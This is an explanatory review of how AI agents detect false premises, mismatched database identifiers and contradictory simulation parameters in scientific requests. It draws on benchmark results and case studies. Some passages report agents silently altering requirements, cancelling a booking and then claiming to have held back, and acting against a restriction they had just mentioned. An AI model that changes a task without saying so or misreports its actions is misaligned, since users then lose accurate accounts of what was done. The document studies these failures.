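# How well AI agents detect false premises in scientific requests and ask for clarification

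## What an inconsistent request is and what an agent can do with it

Scientists use AI agents to search databases, write analysis code and run simulations. An agent is a language model that carries out a task by calling tools. The model writes a short structured command, a program runs it, and the model uses the result to decide what to do next. Users' requests sometimes contain mistakes. A chemist might copy the wrong accession number, or an engineer might ask for two simulation settings that can't be used together. The agent may miss the mistake. If it notices, it has to decide whether to fix the mistake itself and whether to tell the user.

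The request "Collect the binding data for aspirin (CHEMBL5)" is inconsistent because the name and the identifier belong to different drugs. CHEMBL5 is an identifier for one entity in ChEMBL, a database of drug-like molecules and measurements of how strongly they act on proteins. ChEMBL lists aspirin as CHEMBL25, and ChEMBL's *Drug and Compound Questions* gives CHEMBL5 as nalidixic acid, an approved drug for bacterial disease. The user probably left out the 2.

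Anthropic's *Using the ChEMBL Connector in Claude* describes six tools that Claude, the company's model, can use to query the database. One of them, compound_search, finds a molecule by name, ChEMBL ID or chemical structure. Another, get_bioactivity, retrieves measurements such as the IC50, the concentration of a compound that halves a protein's activity. An agent with these tools could retrieve the measurements for CHEMBL5 directly, or it could search for "aspirin", find CHEMBL25 and retrieve the measurements for that compound instead. Neither route would necessarily produce an error message, because CHEMBL5 is a correctly formatted ID for a real compound.

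The format of a ChEMBL ID doesn't show what kind of thing it identifies. ChEMBL's *General Questions* explains that compounds, targets (the proteins and other structures that drugs act on), assays, documents, tissues and cell types all get the same kind of ID. The documentation page *ChEMBL Connector* gives "Look up compound CHEMBL25" and "Look up target CHEMBL203" as sample queries, and only the words "compound" and "target" show which type each ID belongs to. If the user had typed CHEMBL210, which is a target (the human beta-2 adrenergic receptor), a check on the entity type would have found the error. But CHEMBL5 is a compound, as aspirin is, so it passes that check. To find the conflict, someone has to open the record for CHEMBL5 or the one for aspirin and compare it with the request. A model might remember aspirin's ID from its training, but memory is a weak safeguard. *Same molecule,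 Different Knowledge* (2026) found that models given one molecule's structure and another's name often missed the mismatch.

Even the comparison takes some judgement. ChEMBL lists the sodium salt of nalidixic acid separately, as CHEMBL1255939, so a request for "nalidixic acid (CHEMBL1255939)" would fail an exact match. But ChEMBL also treats a parent compound and its salts as a family with the same bioactivity, so the user might be content with either record.

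### Kinds of fault

A false premise is an untrue assumption in a request. "Model how penicillin stops the influenza virus from building its cell wall" contains one, since viruses have no cell wall. An inconsistent request has parts that contradict each other or conflicts with records the agent can check. An example is a request for a molecular simulation at constant volume with a pressure control that resizes the box. Missing information is a detail that the task needs but the request leaves out, such as the pipe's diameter in a request to simulate water flowing through a pipe. An ambiguous request has more than one possible meaning. For example, "Fetch the structure of the human estrogen receptor" could refer to the alpha or the beta receptor. An infeasible task is one that no available tool can complete, such as measuring the melting point of a new compound with access to databases alone.

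Benchmarks for agents define these categories slightly differently. *SCICONVBENCH* (2026), which tests how models turn a conversation into a specification for a simulation, treats missing material properties and missing geometry as ambiguities. It handles conflicts separately, such as a boundary condition (what happens at the edge of the simulated region) that contradicts the stated geometry. Whether a task is infeasible depends on the request as well as the tools. *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?* (2026) removed tools from agents to make tasks impossible, and human checkers confirmed that the task was impossible in 176 of the 187 cases with one tool removed. Some of the other tasks were still possible because another tool did the same job, or because the user had already provided the value that the missing tool would have fetched.

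A false premise can also be an explanation. *MIRAGE-Bench* (2025) includes programming tasks in which the user reports a bug and gives a reasonable but wrong theory of its cause, and it separates these from tasks with impossible goals. A laboratory equivalent would be "The cells died because the incubator ran too warm, so correct the temperature step", when the log shows that the temperature was steady and the growth medium was wrong. The agent can do what the user asked without solving the problem.

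The aspirin request fits two of the definitions, because it assumes that CHEMBL5 is aspirin, which is false, and it conflicts with a record. It is more useful to classify the request by where the evidence of the fault lies. *Do GUI Agents Know When Not to Act?* (2026), on agents that operate a device through its screen, uses instructions that contradict themselves in the wording alone, such as an order to click a circular button shaped like a square. (Another of its examples, the email that is both the oldest and the newest in the inbox, is consistent if the inbox holds only one email.) The wording of the aspirin request contains no such contradiction, so detecting its fault requires information from outside the request, such as a database record.

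The aspirin request is closer in structure to a conflict that Lyu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) built into a simulated online shop in *KC-Bench*. In this kind of conflict, a user gives values for two fields, and only one matches the record that the agent retrieves. In the shop, a customer's email address matches an account but the customer's name does not. In the aspirin request, the identifier matches a record but the name does not. The benchmark also contains false premises that contradict common knowledge. For example, one simulated user believes sushi comes from Korea and asks for the import tariff based on its country of origin. Most of the agents calculated the Korean tariff.

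A model that handles one of these faults well may do badly with the other. MiniMax-M3 handled 68% of the common-knowledge cases correctly and 38% of the mismatched customers, whereas DeepSeek-V4-Flash handled 18% and 65%. These figures come from a single run of 71 and 93 tasks, so the percentages are rough, but the reversal is too large to be explained by that imprecision. The agents also had written policies telling them to correct false premises and verify customers' details, which a chemist's one-line request does not supply.

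*AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared more kinds of fault. Each task had two versions, one sound and one with a single fault, and an agent got credit only if it completed the sound version and held back on the faulty one. Averaged over 17 models, agents got 67% of the pairs right when the fault was a missing tool, and 28% when the sources they consulted disagreed with each other, the category nearest to the aspirin case. Agents seem to have trouble with contradictions whether they find them by using their tools, as with disagreeing sources, or can read them in the request itself. Conflicting constraints, which are visible in the request, had the next-lowest score, about 33%, and across the whole benchmark the point at which a fault became visible did not predict how hard it was.

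### What the agent can do, and what the user gets

Six responses to the aspirin request are open to an agent, and they leave the user in quite different positions.

| Response | What the agent does | What the user ends up holding |
|---|---|---|
| Run it literally | Collects the measurements for CHEMBL5 | Data on nalidixic acid, perhaps under the heading "aspirin" |
| Repair silently | Collects the measurements for CHEMBL25 and does not mention the change | Data on aspirin, and a wrong ID still in the notes |
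| Repair and flag | Collects the same data and adds that CHEMBL5 is nalidixic acid | Data on aspirin, and the chance to correct either the ID or the agent |
| Look it up | Reads the records for CHEMBL5 and for aspirin before collecting anything | Nothing yet |
| Ask | Asks whether the user wants aspirin (CHEMBL25) or nalidixic acid (CHEMBL5) | A question, and the right data after one reply |
| Refuse | Declines to collect the data | No data, and at best an explanation |

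When an agent runs an inconsistent request literally, the damage depends on who or what uses the output. Aspirin irreversibly inhibits the enzymes COX-1 and COX-2, according to the US translational-science centre NCATS. The entry for nalidixic acid in DrugCentral, a drug database, instead lists DNA gyrase, a bacterial enzyme, and an IC50 of about 8 micromolar at a serotonin receptor. A pharmacologist looking for aspirin's targets would expect COX-1 and COX-2 and notice the error at once, but a script collecting potency values for three hundred compounds would continue without flagging it.

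If the user did mean aspirin, a silent repair returns the correct data, but the wrong identifier stays in the spreadsheet, where the next person or agent may take it literally. The agent can also guess wrong. If the user was working through a list of antibiotics and typed the wrong name beside the right ID, the agent returns data on a painkiller with no hint that it made a choice. Flagging the repair takes one more sentence and removes most of this risk, provided the user reads it.

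Models differ in how they handle inconsistent requests. In *AgentHabit*, Song, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran 18 models on 86 everyday tasks and used another model to label each agent's behaviour. When a user's requirements could not all be met, most GPT and Claude models explained the conflict and offered a workable alternative. Models from Qwen and especially Google more often gave answers that broke or changed the requirements without making this clear. The labelling model agreed with the majority of human annotators in about 84% of the cases used to check it, which is adequate for identifying broad differences between model families. However, the study puts breaking a requirement and changing it in the same category. For the aspirin request, breaking a requirement would be a literal run and changing one would be a silent repair, and the two would produce different data.

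Looking something up is a step toward one of the other responses. A couple of read-only calls show that the name and the ID disagree, but not which of them the user meant. The rest of the conversation sometimes does show this. If every other compound in the project is a painkiller, for example, it is safe to assume the user meant aspirin. Xu, Wan and Zhao (2026), in *EA-Bench*, a test of office-type tasks with flawed instructions, hold that an agent must ask when the available evidence cannot settle which of two conflicting statements has authority. How much evidence is enough depends on how much harm a wrong guess would do. Refusing the aspirin request outright makes little sense, since a question would give the user the same warning and let them correct the request.

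### Detecting, flagging and asking

These six responses involve three steps. Detection means that the agent notices the fault. Flagging means telling the user about it. Asking means asking the user a question whose answer would settle how to proceed. An agent can detect a fault without flagging it, as in a deliberate silent repair, and it can flag a fault without asking, as when it repairs the request and says so.

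*ClashBench* (2026) studies agents that find a resource they need already in use, and it has separate labels for recognising the conflict, reporting it and requesting a decision. An agent recognises the conflict only if it connects what it observes to the particular clash, so an error message in the tool output does not count unless the agent interprets it. It reports the conflict only if a message visible to the user explains the clash and its consequence; hidden reasoning does not count. It requests a decision only if it asks the user to choose or authorise an option before disrupting anything. Another label covers agents that report the problem and stop, leaving the choice to the user without formally asking.

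Other benchmarks merge the steps, and their terms can mislead. The "error detection rate" in *SCICONVBENCH* is the share of planted conflicts that the assistant explicitly raises before it finalises the specification. In the terms used here, that is a flagging rate, and an agent that noticed a conflict and quietly fixed it would score zero. Liu and colleagues count both refusals and clarification questions as successes, so their headline score does not measure how often agents asked.

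Detection is the hardest of the three to measure, because an agent can produce a correct result without detecting the error. An agent that searched ChEMBL for "aspirin" and ignored the identifier would return the same table as one that noticed the error and corrected it without saying so. An evaluator could tell the two apart only from the record of their tool calls and reasoning, and perhaps not even then. Xu and colleagues encountered a version of this problem on their easier tasks, where 22.7% of the successful results under flawed instructions came from agents that had not obtained the information needed to justify them. Some of these agents had correctly guessed a value that only the user could know.

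A lookup does not guarantee detection either. In the *AgentAbstain* tasks where the fault emerged only through tool use, 74% of the failures came after a tool had returned the result that revealed the fault, and the agent continued anyway. Some agents mentioned a restriction and then did what it forbade. For the aspirin request, the equivalent failure would be opening the record headed "nalidixic acid" and recording its contents under aspirin.

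### What changes when the model can act

Before 2025, researchers studied these faults mostly in question answering and conversation, where a model only produces text. In *A Survey of LLM Alignment*, Chang, Lu and colleagues (2025) review that work, including ContraDoc, a set of long documents with contradictions marked by human annotators, and CDConv, a collection of contradictions in chatbot conversations. They consider false information in a request more misleading than inconsistency, because it contains no obvious contradiction and the model has to compare it with what it already knows.

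In that setting, the worst outcome is a wrong answer, which the user can still question. An agent, however, may already have acted by the time the fault appears. When Liu and colleagues asked agents to cancel a flight and rebook under contradictory instructions, seven models cancelled first and raised the contradiction only after the original seat was gone. In 2.6% of runs on faulty tasks, the agent acted and then told the user it had held back. This is the worst combination for the user, who has no reason to check.

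The aspirin request is harmless at first, because collecting binding data changes nothing in the world. Harm can follow if the agent then uses the wrong compound's data to choose which compounds to test. In *Molecular LLM Agents*, a survey of agents for chemistry, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) warn that an error in a decision made in text can lead to an invalid calculation, an expensive simulation or a physical experiment.

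Liu and colleagues found no sign that agents are more careful when the consequences are greater. On faulty versions of tasks that asked only for information, the agents correctly held back 61.8% of the time, compared with 58.5% for tasks that involved changing something, such as sending an email or deleting a file. The study covered models up to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, which newer ones have since replaced.

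## Identifiers that refer to a different compound

Before an agent can say that a database ID belongs to the wrong compound, it needs a rule for when two identifiers refer to the same compound. Chemists have no single rule. A pharmacologist can usually treat a drug and its sodium salt as one substance, but a technician weighing out powder can't, because a gram of the salt contains less than a gram of the drug. An agent will report mistakes that aren't there if its rule is too strict, and miss real ones if the rule is too loose.

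### A test for "the same compound"

*Reconciling Inconsistent Molecular Structures from Biochemical Databases* (Eriksen, Andersen and colleagues, 2023) gives a definition of "same compound" that a program can check. It distinguishes structural identifiers, which encode the molecule itself, from symbolic identifiers, which only point to a database entry. A SMILES string is structural because it writes out a molecule's atoms and bonds as a line of text, such as CC(=O)Oc1ccccc1C(=O)O for aspirin, and software can rebuild the molecule from it. ChEMBL IDs are symbolic, as are PubChem CIDs, the numbers of compound entries in the PubChem database. Two identifiers co-refer if they lead to the same structure, so whether they co-refer depends on how closely one compares the structures.

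The definition treats a structure as a graph, with atoms as points and bonds as lines. The program always compares the elements and the bond types. A chemist can choose to ignore any of five further details: separate fragments, isotopes, charge, tautomerism and stereochemistry. For each detail there is a standardisation function, which takes a structure and removes that detail from it. Two structures G₁ and G₂ count as the same compound when S(G₁) = S(G₂), where S applies the functions for every detail the chemist has decided to ignore. Methanol (CH₃OH) and methoxide (CH₃O⁻), for example, are the same if the comparison ignores charge and different if it doesn't. (The paper's own worked example has these two results the wrong way round.)

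The structure of the salt sodium nalidixate has two unconnected pieces, a sodium ion and a negatively charged drug molecule. The fragment function keeps the piece with the most non-hydrogen atoms, which is the drug, and the charge function then adds back the missing hydrogen to give nalidixic acid. The fragment function picks the wrong piece when the other part of the salt is bigger than the drug. Pyrantel pamoate, a worming medicine, pairs pyrantel (14 non-hydrogen atoms) with pamoic acid (29), so the function would keep the pamoic acid and discard the drug.

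Tautomers are forms of a molecule that turn into each other when a hydrogen atom moves, such as 2-hydroxypyridine and 2-pyridone. The standardisation function picks one form to represent them all. Databases often draw different forms of the same molecule. Eriksen and colleagues found the sugar 5-deoxy-D-ribose as an open chain in PubChem and as a ring in ChEBI, another database of small molecules. The sugar switches between these forms in water, so a user who pairs its name with either record is not making a mistake.

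Stereoisomers have the same atoms and bonds in a different spatial arrangement, and whether confusing them matters depends on the task. The antidepressant citalopram is a mixture of two mirror-image molecules, one of which, escitalopram, is also sold as a separate drug at different doses. If a request names escitalopram but gives citalopram's ID, the mismatch matters for a binding study but not for a molecular weight calculation.

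A retired ID may still be usable. MetaNetX, a database that links models of metabolism, records its retired entries, so a program can trace an old ID to its current replacement. If the curators merged two entries, the old ID still leads to one compound. But they also split entries, which leaves the old ID with two successors. The agent then needs other evidence or a reply from the user to choose between them.

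Standardisation cannot correct a mistyped digit. Symbolic IDs have no chemical meaning, so an ID with a wrong or missing digit usually belongs to an unrelated compound, as when someone types CHEMBL5 for CHEMBL25. The last digit of a CAS Registry Number, an identifier widely used on chemical labels, is a check digit calculated from the others, so it can reveal typing errors. Aspirin's number is 50-78-2, and the sum 8×1 + 7×2 + 0×3 + 5×4 is 42, which ends in the check digit, 2. If someone swaps the 7 and the 8, the sum becomes 43 and the number fails the test. ChEMBL IDs and PubChem CIDs have no check digit.

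### How often databases disagree about a structure

The number of apparent mismatches depends heavily on which details are counted. Eriksen and colleagues built their definition into a program, StructRecon, and ran it on the 2,138 compounds in a standard model of the core metabolism of the bacterium *E. coli*. For each compound, the program started from one ID, followed links through six databases and collected every structure it reached. After the team set aside 136 large molecules such as transfer RNAs, 2,002 compounds remained. Of these, 1,459 (72.88%) had a single structure when the program ignored all five details, but only 492 (24.58%) did when it counted stereochemistry and ignored the other four.

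An agent that used the stricter setting, which includes stereochemistry, would see conflicts for 1,453 compounds. For 967 of these, nearly half of all the compounds checked, the databases disagreed only on stereochemistry. Some of those disagreements could matter. In others, one record may give the spatial arrangement while another omits it, and a SMILES string has no marker for the omission. An agent comparing just two records would see fewer conflicts, because StructRecon counted any disagreement within a network of about 32 linked identifiers per compound.

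For the 486 compounds that still had several structures at the loosest setting, StructRecon scored each structure by how easily a random walk along the database links would reach it. It chose the top structure if the runner-up scored less than half as much, and otherwise left the choice to a person. Water was one of the 486 because one database linked water's ID to the entry for the oxide ion. The oxide ion scored 7% as much as H₂O, so StructRecon chose H₂O. For 5-methylthio-D-ribose, which the databases mix up with a similarly named sugar, the runner-up scored 59% as much as the top structure, so StructRecon left the choice to a person even though the top structure was correct. The scoring raised the share of compounds with a settled structure to 85.11%.

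That percentage measures agreement, and databases can agree because they contain the same copied mistake. Wang, Kang and Zhang (2026) merged three databases of herbal medicines for *A disease-contextualized atlas of proteome-scale molecular influences of natural products*. Two overlapped so much that the team warned against treating a match between them as independent evidence.

Wang and colleagues also found cases where comparing identifiers would match different structures. An InChIKey is a short code that software computes from a molecule's structure, and chemists often use it to check whether two records match. In PubChem, the team found 66 groups of entries that shared a full InChIKey. When they compared the structures atom by atom, including stereochemistry, only one pair of entries was identical. Tautomers may explain some of the rest, since many tautomers of a compound share the same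 standard InChIKey.

In materials science, one name can also refer to different crystal structures in different chemical systems. *ORCHID* (2026) found such names when linking thermodynamic data to databases of computed materials. Its developers recorded each conflict in a public list instead of resolving it silently, so later users can see which identities are uncertain.

### What a model does with two conflicting identifiers

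An agent with database access can apply the test above by opening both records. Without a lookup, it has to rely on what its model knows. *Same molecule, Different Knowledge* measured that knowledge with ChemIDBench, a set of 896 approved drugs from ChEMBL, each listed with its everyday name, systematic chemical name and SMILES string. The selection started with 3,025 drugs and excluded salts, mixtures and duplicate structures. This avoids most of the hard cases, so a name that doesn't fit a structure is nearly always a real mismatch. The paper tested seven open models with 7 to 72 billion parameters. Two ChemDFM models had extra training in chemistry, and the other five were general-purpose Qwen and Llama models.

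The models' accuracy depended on both the identifier and the question. Given a drug's everyday name, they correctly identified what it treats in 22.5% to 43.5% of cases, but given the SMILES string for the same drugs, they were correct in only 0.9% to 3.7%. The SMILES string worked better for determining whether the molecule contains a benzene ring, with 80.1% to 94.6% correct, compared with 57.9% to 76.7% from the name. This makes sense because medical writing refers to drugs by name, while a ring can be read off the SMILES string.

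In the next test, six of the models received a phrase that presented the structure of one drug, A, and the name of another, B, as belonging to the same molecule. Each question came in a separate prompt.

| Question | Identifier that the answers followed | Conflicting identifiers | One identifier alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is it called? | B's name | 60.4–86.8% gave B's name, 0–1.0% gave A's | Not applicable |
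| What does it treat? | B's name | 17.4–43.2% correct for B | 23.0–44.1% (B's name) |
| Does it contain a benzene ring? | A's structure | 75.9–95.3% correct for A | 80.2–94.5% (A's SMILES) |

If the prompt gave aspirin's structure and called it nalidixic acid, a model that followed this pattern would describe an antibacterial drug with a benzene ring. Each claim would look reasonable by itself, but together they match neither compound, because aspirin isn't an antibacterial and nalidixic acid has no benzene ring.

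Some rows of the table are stronger evidence than others. B's name was in the prompt, so a model could answer the first question by copying it. Many drugs contain a benzene ring, so an answer that is right for A is often right for B too. Counting nitrogen atoms is a better test of whether the models used A's structure. On that question the largest model, Qwen2-72B, scored 59.9% for A with the conflicting name and about 62% without it. The treatment question is the most informative about whether the models used B's name, because they had to recall a fact about B. A's structure barely affected their answers to it.

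None of those prompts contained a hint that anything was wrong. In a separate test, five of the models had to say in one word whether a label correctly identified a structure. They rejected the wrong name in 28.5% to 84.3% of cases when it belonged to a drug of a very different size, but in only 17.5% to 43.1% when it belonged to a structurally similar drug.

| Model | Similar wrong names rejected | Correct names rejected | d′ |
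|---|---|---|---|
| ChemDFM-v2.0-14B | 36.9% | 6.4% | 1.19 |
| ChemDFM-v1.5-8B | 43.1% | 34.5% | 0.22 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 38.6% | 23.5% | 0.43 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 17.5% | 12.7% | 0.21 |
| Qwen2-72B | 22.2% | 8.3% | 0.62 |

The middle column gives the false alarms (correct names rejected), and accounting for them changes the ranking. ChemDFM-v1.5-8B rejected the most wrong names but also a third of the correct ones. The score d′ = Z(H) − Z(F) takes both into account, where H is the share of wrong names rejected, F is the share of correct names rejected, and Z converts a share into standard deviations on a bell curve. A model that couldn't tell wrong names from correct ones would score zero.

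Even the best of these models would check real data poorly, because most real labels are right. If one label in a hundred were wrong, and all the wrong names were of the similar kind, ChemDFM-v2.0-14B would reject about seven labels in a hundred, and only about one in eighteen of those rejections would be correct.

### Why a model can know a fact and still miss the conflict

These failures occur even for many drugs whose structures the models recognise. For 576 structures, ChemDFM-v2.0-14B picked the right name in each of three separate two-choice questions. When asked what those drugs treat, it was right 42.7% of the time from the name and 4.0% from the SMILES string. A model that guessed would get all three questions right one time in eight, but the results were similar for the 62 structures that the model named correctly without being given options. For those, it scored 40.3% from the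 name and 3.2% from the SMILES string.

The study uses the term "cross-identifier binding failure" for cases where a model can retrieve a compound's name from its structure and a fact from the name, but can't retrieve the fact directly from the structure. Such a model is unlikely to detect a conflict between a structure and a name, because it can't retrieve medical facts from the structure that the name could contradict.

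To find out whether the missing step lies in the model's internal processing, the study used activation patching, which copies part of a model's internal state from one run into another. One run began with the drug's name and the other with its SMILES string, and both ended with the words "is primarily used to treat". At a chosen layer, the experimenters copied the state at the last token of the name run, pasted it over the matching state in the SMILES run, and let that run continue. They measured how far this moved the log-probability of the correct disease:

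recovery = (patched − SMILES) / (name − SMILES)

A recovery of 100% means the patched run did as well as the run with the name. At the best layer, average recovery ranged from 76.4% to 138.4% across the seven models. When the pasted state came from a drug with a different use, the correct disease became less likely.

So the later layers can produce the right answer if they receive a suitable state, but the SMILES string doesn't lead the model to build one. That state may contain the answer itself rather than the molecule's identity, because the best layers for patching were between half and five-sixths of the way through the model, and by then the name run may already have retrieved the disease. The comparison drug can't distinguish these possibilities because it differed from the original in both identity and use. A patch from a different drug with the same use would distinguish them.

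The study also tested symbolic IDs, which, unlike SMILES strings, don't describe the molecule. It used human proteins and their accessions in the protein database UniProt, such as P04637. Five models all scored 0.0% at giving the gene symbol for each accession. At naming where in the cell the protein is found, they scored between 0% and 23.9%, less than they would have by always choosing the most common location. When the prompt paired an accession with the wrong gene symbol, four of the five models repeated the wrong symbol in 85.3% to 99.4% of cases. A model that can't link an accession to its gene has nothing to compare the symbol with, so it can't detect a mistyped accession without looking it up.

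### Teaching a model the missing link

When a model is edited to change a fact about a drug under its everyday name, the change usually doesn't carry over reliably to the drug's SMILES string. The experimenters used two standard editing methods to give drugs a false new use, then asked about the same drugs by SMILES string. The change carried over reliably in only two of eight combinations of model and method.

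Binding Self-Distillation directly trains the link between a drug's SMILES string and what the model associates with the drug's name. It uses two copies of the same model. The teacher receives both the SMILES string and the name, while the student receives only the SMILES string. The teacher stays fixed, and training adjusts a small set of weights added to the student so that its next-token predictions resemble the teacher's. Specifically, training reduces the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. The prompts use general openings such as "is known for" and training includes no correct answers, so the student learns only what the model already associates with the name.

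The study then checked up to four facts per drug: its use, its target in the body, how it works and its therapeutic class. With only the SMILES string, ChemDFM-v2.0-14B's average rose from 0.05 correct facts per drug to 0.87, compared with 1.01 when the prompt included the name. Qwen2-72B's average rose from 0.01 to 0.85, compared with 1.34 with the name. These averages cover only drugs whose use the model already knew by name.

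Binding Self-Distillation has a drawback for agents: each drug needs its own extra weights, and training requires the correct name, so someone must already have matched the structure to the name. An agent with a database could look the name up instead. The study imitated this lookup by adding the ChEMBL name to the prompt, which closed 83.6% to 98.8% of the gap between using the SMILES string and using the name. The study did not test whether Binding Self-Distillation helps a model spot wrong labels. If the name used in training were wrong, the model would presumably learn the mistake.

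ChemIDBench provides little evidence about how today's best agents would behave. Its models are much smaller than those that run current agents. They had no tools and were instructed to give short answers without explanation, which left no room to reason through a structure. Evidence on stronger systems is less detailed. *Can AI Agents Do the Work of Drug Discovery?* (Siegel, 2026) describes a test in which agents used databases and software to solve 82 problems written by drug-discovery experts. The strongest agents, with models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, solved about half. In one recurring failure, an agent worked on entirely the wrong subject without noticing and gave a confident answer. Siegel doesn't give the number of such cases, so they show that access to tools doesn't prevent the mistake, but not how often it happens.

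### Swapped crystal structures in El Agente Gráfico

*El Agente Gráfico* (Bai, Aldossary and colleagues, 2026) reports a mismatch that nobody had planted. The study concerns metal-organic frameworks, porous crystals in which organic molecules link metal atoms. Chemists who make a new framework usually deposit its crystal structure in a central archive and print the deposition number, a symbolic identifier like a ChEMBL ID, in their paper.

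The user asked two coding agents to each build a program that would read such papers, extract each framework's measured surface area, find the deposited structure, calculate the surface area from it and compare the two values. One agent was the team's own system, Gráfico, running on GPT-5.6 Sol. The other was Claude Code, running on Claude Opus 4.8 for most of its steps and Claude Fable 5 for the rest. The agents developed their programs on five papers and then ran them on three they had not seen. The structure files were already on disk, each named by its deposition number.

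One of the first five papers described two frameworks, UNSW-100 and UNSW-101, and gave their deposition numbers as 2448651 and 2448652, respectively. The deposited files were the other way around. File 2448651 was labeled UNSW-101 and contained bromine, which according to the paper is present in UNSW-101 but not in UNSW-100. File 2448652 contained UNSW-100.

Gráfico found the swap while developing its program and added a general identity check. Before each calculation, the program compared the paper's description of the framework with the file's contents, including the name, characteristic elements and crystal symmetry. If they disagreed, the program did not run the calculation, and this check blocked both UNSW frameworks.

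Claude Code's program matched each deposition number to the filename without checking the file's contents. It calculated a surface area of zero for UNSW-100, while the paper reported 1,490 square metres per gram. Such a mismatch was poor evidence of a wrong structure, because Gráfico's program also calculated zero for three frameworks whose files had passed its identity check and whose reported areas ranged from 317 to 796 square metres per gram. A calculated area can differ from a measured one for many reasons, such as solvent left in the pores.

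The three unseen papers included another swap, between the zirconium frameworks Zr-abtc and Zr-tptc-(Me)₂. Gráfico's check, unchanged since the first stage, blocked both. Claude Code's program used the wrong file again and gave Zr-abtc a surface area of 2,907, more than double the reported 1,318.

The user then asked Gráfico why it had blocked the frameworks. Gráfico described the conflicts and proposed a repair, which the user authorised. It wrote a list of exceptions specifying which file the program should use for each of the four frameworks. Each exception kept the paper's original deposition number on record, named the replacement file and required at least three independent pieces of evidence that the replacement was right. With the correct file, the calculated area for Zr-abtc was 1,192, within 10% of the reported value.

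The user's instructions were correct, but the papers and the files disagreed about which number belonged to which structure. Bai and colleagues treated the papers' assignments as correct for the comparison. They did not establish whether the papers listed the numbers in the wrong order or the structures were deposited under the wrong numbers. Gráfico's repair works in either case because it leaves the printed numbers unchanged and records the substitution.

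The check also wrongly blocked one framework, Zr-bptc, because its file listed the atoms but lacked the chemical formula that the program looked for. During the repair, the agent changed the program to read the list of atoms instead. In total, the check blocked three frameworks from the three unseen papers, two of them correctly.

The comparison used one run per agent, and the agents had different models and surrounding software, so it can't show that one system is generally more careful than the other. Claude Code had written more tests for its program, 23 against Gráfico's three at that stage, but none of the 23 compared the material in the paper with the material in the file.

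### How common wrong identifiers are

Two of the eight papers in that study had swapped structures, but eight papers are far too few to estimate a rate. StructRecon's results offer a rough guide for metabolites. For 24.28% of the compounds, the linked databases led to more than one structure even at the loosest setting. Some of these conflicts come from wrong links, such as the one from water to the oxide ion, and others from uncertainty over how to draw a molecule, so the share of wrong identifiers must be lower. The figure also describes links across six databases and does not measure the error rate within ChEMBL or PubChem.

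An identifier can also point to the right material while the record behind it is faulty. *LitMOF* (2025) uses agents to find and correct such faults in a database of metal-organic frameworks by comparing each structure with the original paper. Its developers checked 1,000 of the corrected structures by hand and found 12 invalid. Nine of those came from the 400 structures with missing or misplaced hydrogen atoms, and three from the 200 with disordered atoms. They sampled a fixed number of structures for each type of fault, so the results show how well the corrections worked, not how common the faults were. The success rate of almost 99% suggests that agents can repair such records well when they have the original paper.

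Language models also introduce mix-ups when they compile data. *Auditing a superconducting database built by a large language model* (2026) gives examples of superconducting temperatures listed under the wrong material. The database at one point listed 39 kelvin, the value for magnesium diboride, under a copper-oxide superconductor, because one paragraph mentioned both. It also listed 109 kelvin for ordinary iron selenide (FeSe), which becomes superconducting near 8 kelvin. The higher value belongs to a layer of iron selenide one molecule thick on a particular surface. The source sentence contained both "FeSe" and the number, so a check that only looked for the two together would have passed it. An agent that used these entries to correct a user would have replaced a right value with a wrong one.

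### When the user is right and the record is wrong

Long-trusted reference works also contain errors. According to Chemical Processing's *Double Check Your Physical Properties Data*, three major references gave different boiling points for more than half of 73 common chemicals, and some differences were large enough to affect engineering calculations. One of them, the *CRC Handbook*, gives inconsistent data for the same compound depending on how the book indexes it. So an engineer could copy a boiling point correctly from one entry, and an agent that looked up the compound under another name could conclude that the engineer had made a mistake.

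Even when several independent methods disagree with a record, overruling it can be a mistake. *How good are universal MLIPs for alloys?* (2026) compared AFLOW, a database of computed materials, with machine-learned potentials, which are programs (not language models) that estimate the energy of an arrangement of atoms. Where several potentials disagreed with AFLOW, the study checked another database. That database contradicted AFLOW in 3,151 cases, so the potentials had often found a real problem. But it agreed with AFLOW, indicating that the potentials were all wrong, in 11% of the disagreements under one way of matching the crystals and 16% under a stricter one.

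Language models can be wrong about the scientific record in less obvious ways. In November 2026, a post on X reported that Claude Opus 5.5 had found 872 major errors in published astrophysics papers. Durrett (2026) replied in *In defense of astrophysics* that many of them were the model's own errors. The post described 50,000 papers as audited, but most had only been through a shallow screening for problems such as plagiarism and retractions, and the 872 errors came from a closer reading of 659. Paul Torrey, an astrophysicist who works with Durrett, looked at a few of the claims about papers he knew. The first item on the list concerned a paper's claim that its simulations matched observations. Torrey thought the wording was perhaps generous but supported by the evidence. The model's proposed correction relied on one calibration that researchers in the field generally avoid because of its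 known uncertainty.

Torrey's handful of cases shows that a model can mistake a matter of expert judgement for a factual error even when it has the whole paper, but it doesn't give an error rate for the other claims. Torrey could catch this because the list gave each alleged error alongside its source paper and the model's correction.

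## Contradictory instructions in simulation requests

A simulation request can contradict itself even when every number in it looks reasonable. Suppose an engineer types: "Simulate water flowing past a cylinder 0.1 m across at 0.5 m/s, with a kinematic viscosity of 10⁻⁶ m²/s and a Reynolds number of 100." The Reynolds number (Re) compares a fluid's inertia with its viscosity. It isn't a free choice here, because the speed U, the diameter L and the kinematic viscosity ν already determine it:

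Re = U × L / ν = 0.5 × 0.1 / 0.000001 = 50,000

The two Reynolds numbers differ by a factor of 500 and describe different flows. At 100, the water behind the cylinder forms smooth, regular vortices. At 50,000, the wake is turbulent, and the simulation normally needs a turbulence model.

An agent can find this fault with just the formula and the four numbers, without consulting a database. Choosing the repair is harder because the wording doesn't show which value the engineer got wrong. The request becomes consistent if the speed drops to 1 mm/s, the diameter shrinks to 0.2 mm, the viscosity rises 500-fold (in which case the fluid isn't water), or the Reynolds number changes to 50,000.

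The simulator may not report the contradiction, because many flow solvers take the speed, geometry and viscosity as inputs, not the Reynolds number. An agent that entered the given values would simulate a flow at a Reynolds number of 50,000, and the engineer might label the result as 100.

Published data contain mismatches of this kind. *MatOS* (2026), which describes an agent system for materials research, includes a check on CFDBench, a dataset of fluid simulations. One case is a box of fluid, 0.01 m wide, with a sliding lid. The paper that introduced the dataset gives a lid speed of 10 m/s and a viscosity of 10⁻⁵ m²/s, which imply a Reynolds number of 10,000. Smooth-flow simulations at Reynolds numbers of 10, 100 and 200 matched the stored horizontal velocities only loosely, with correlations of 0.78 to 0.87, while a turbulent simulation at 10,000 reached 0.961. *MatOS* concludes that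 the lid speed, density and viscosity recorded with that part of the dataset need correcting.

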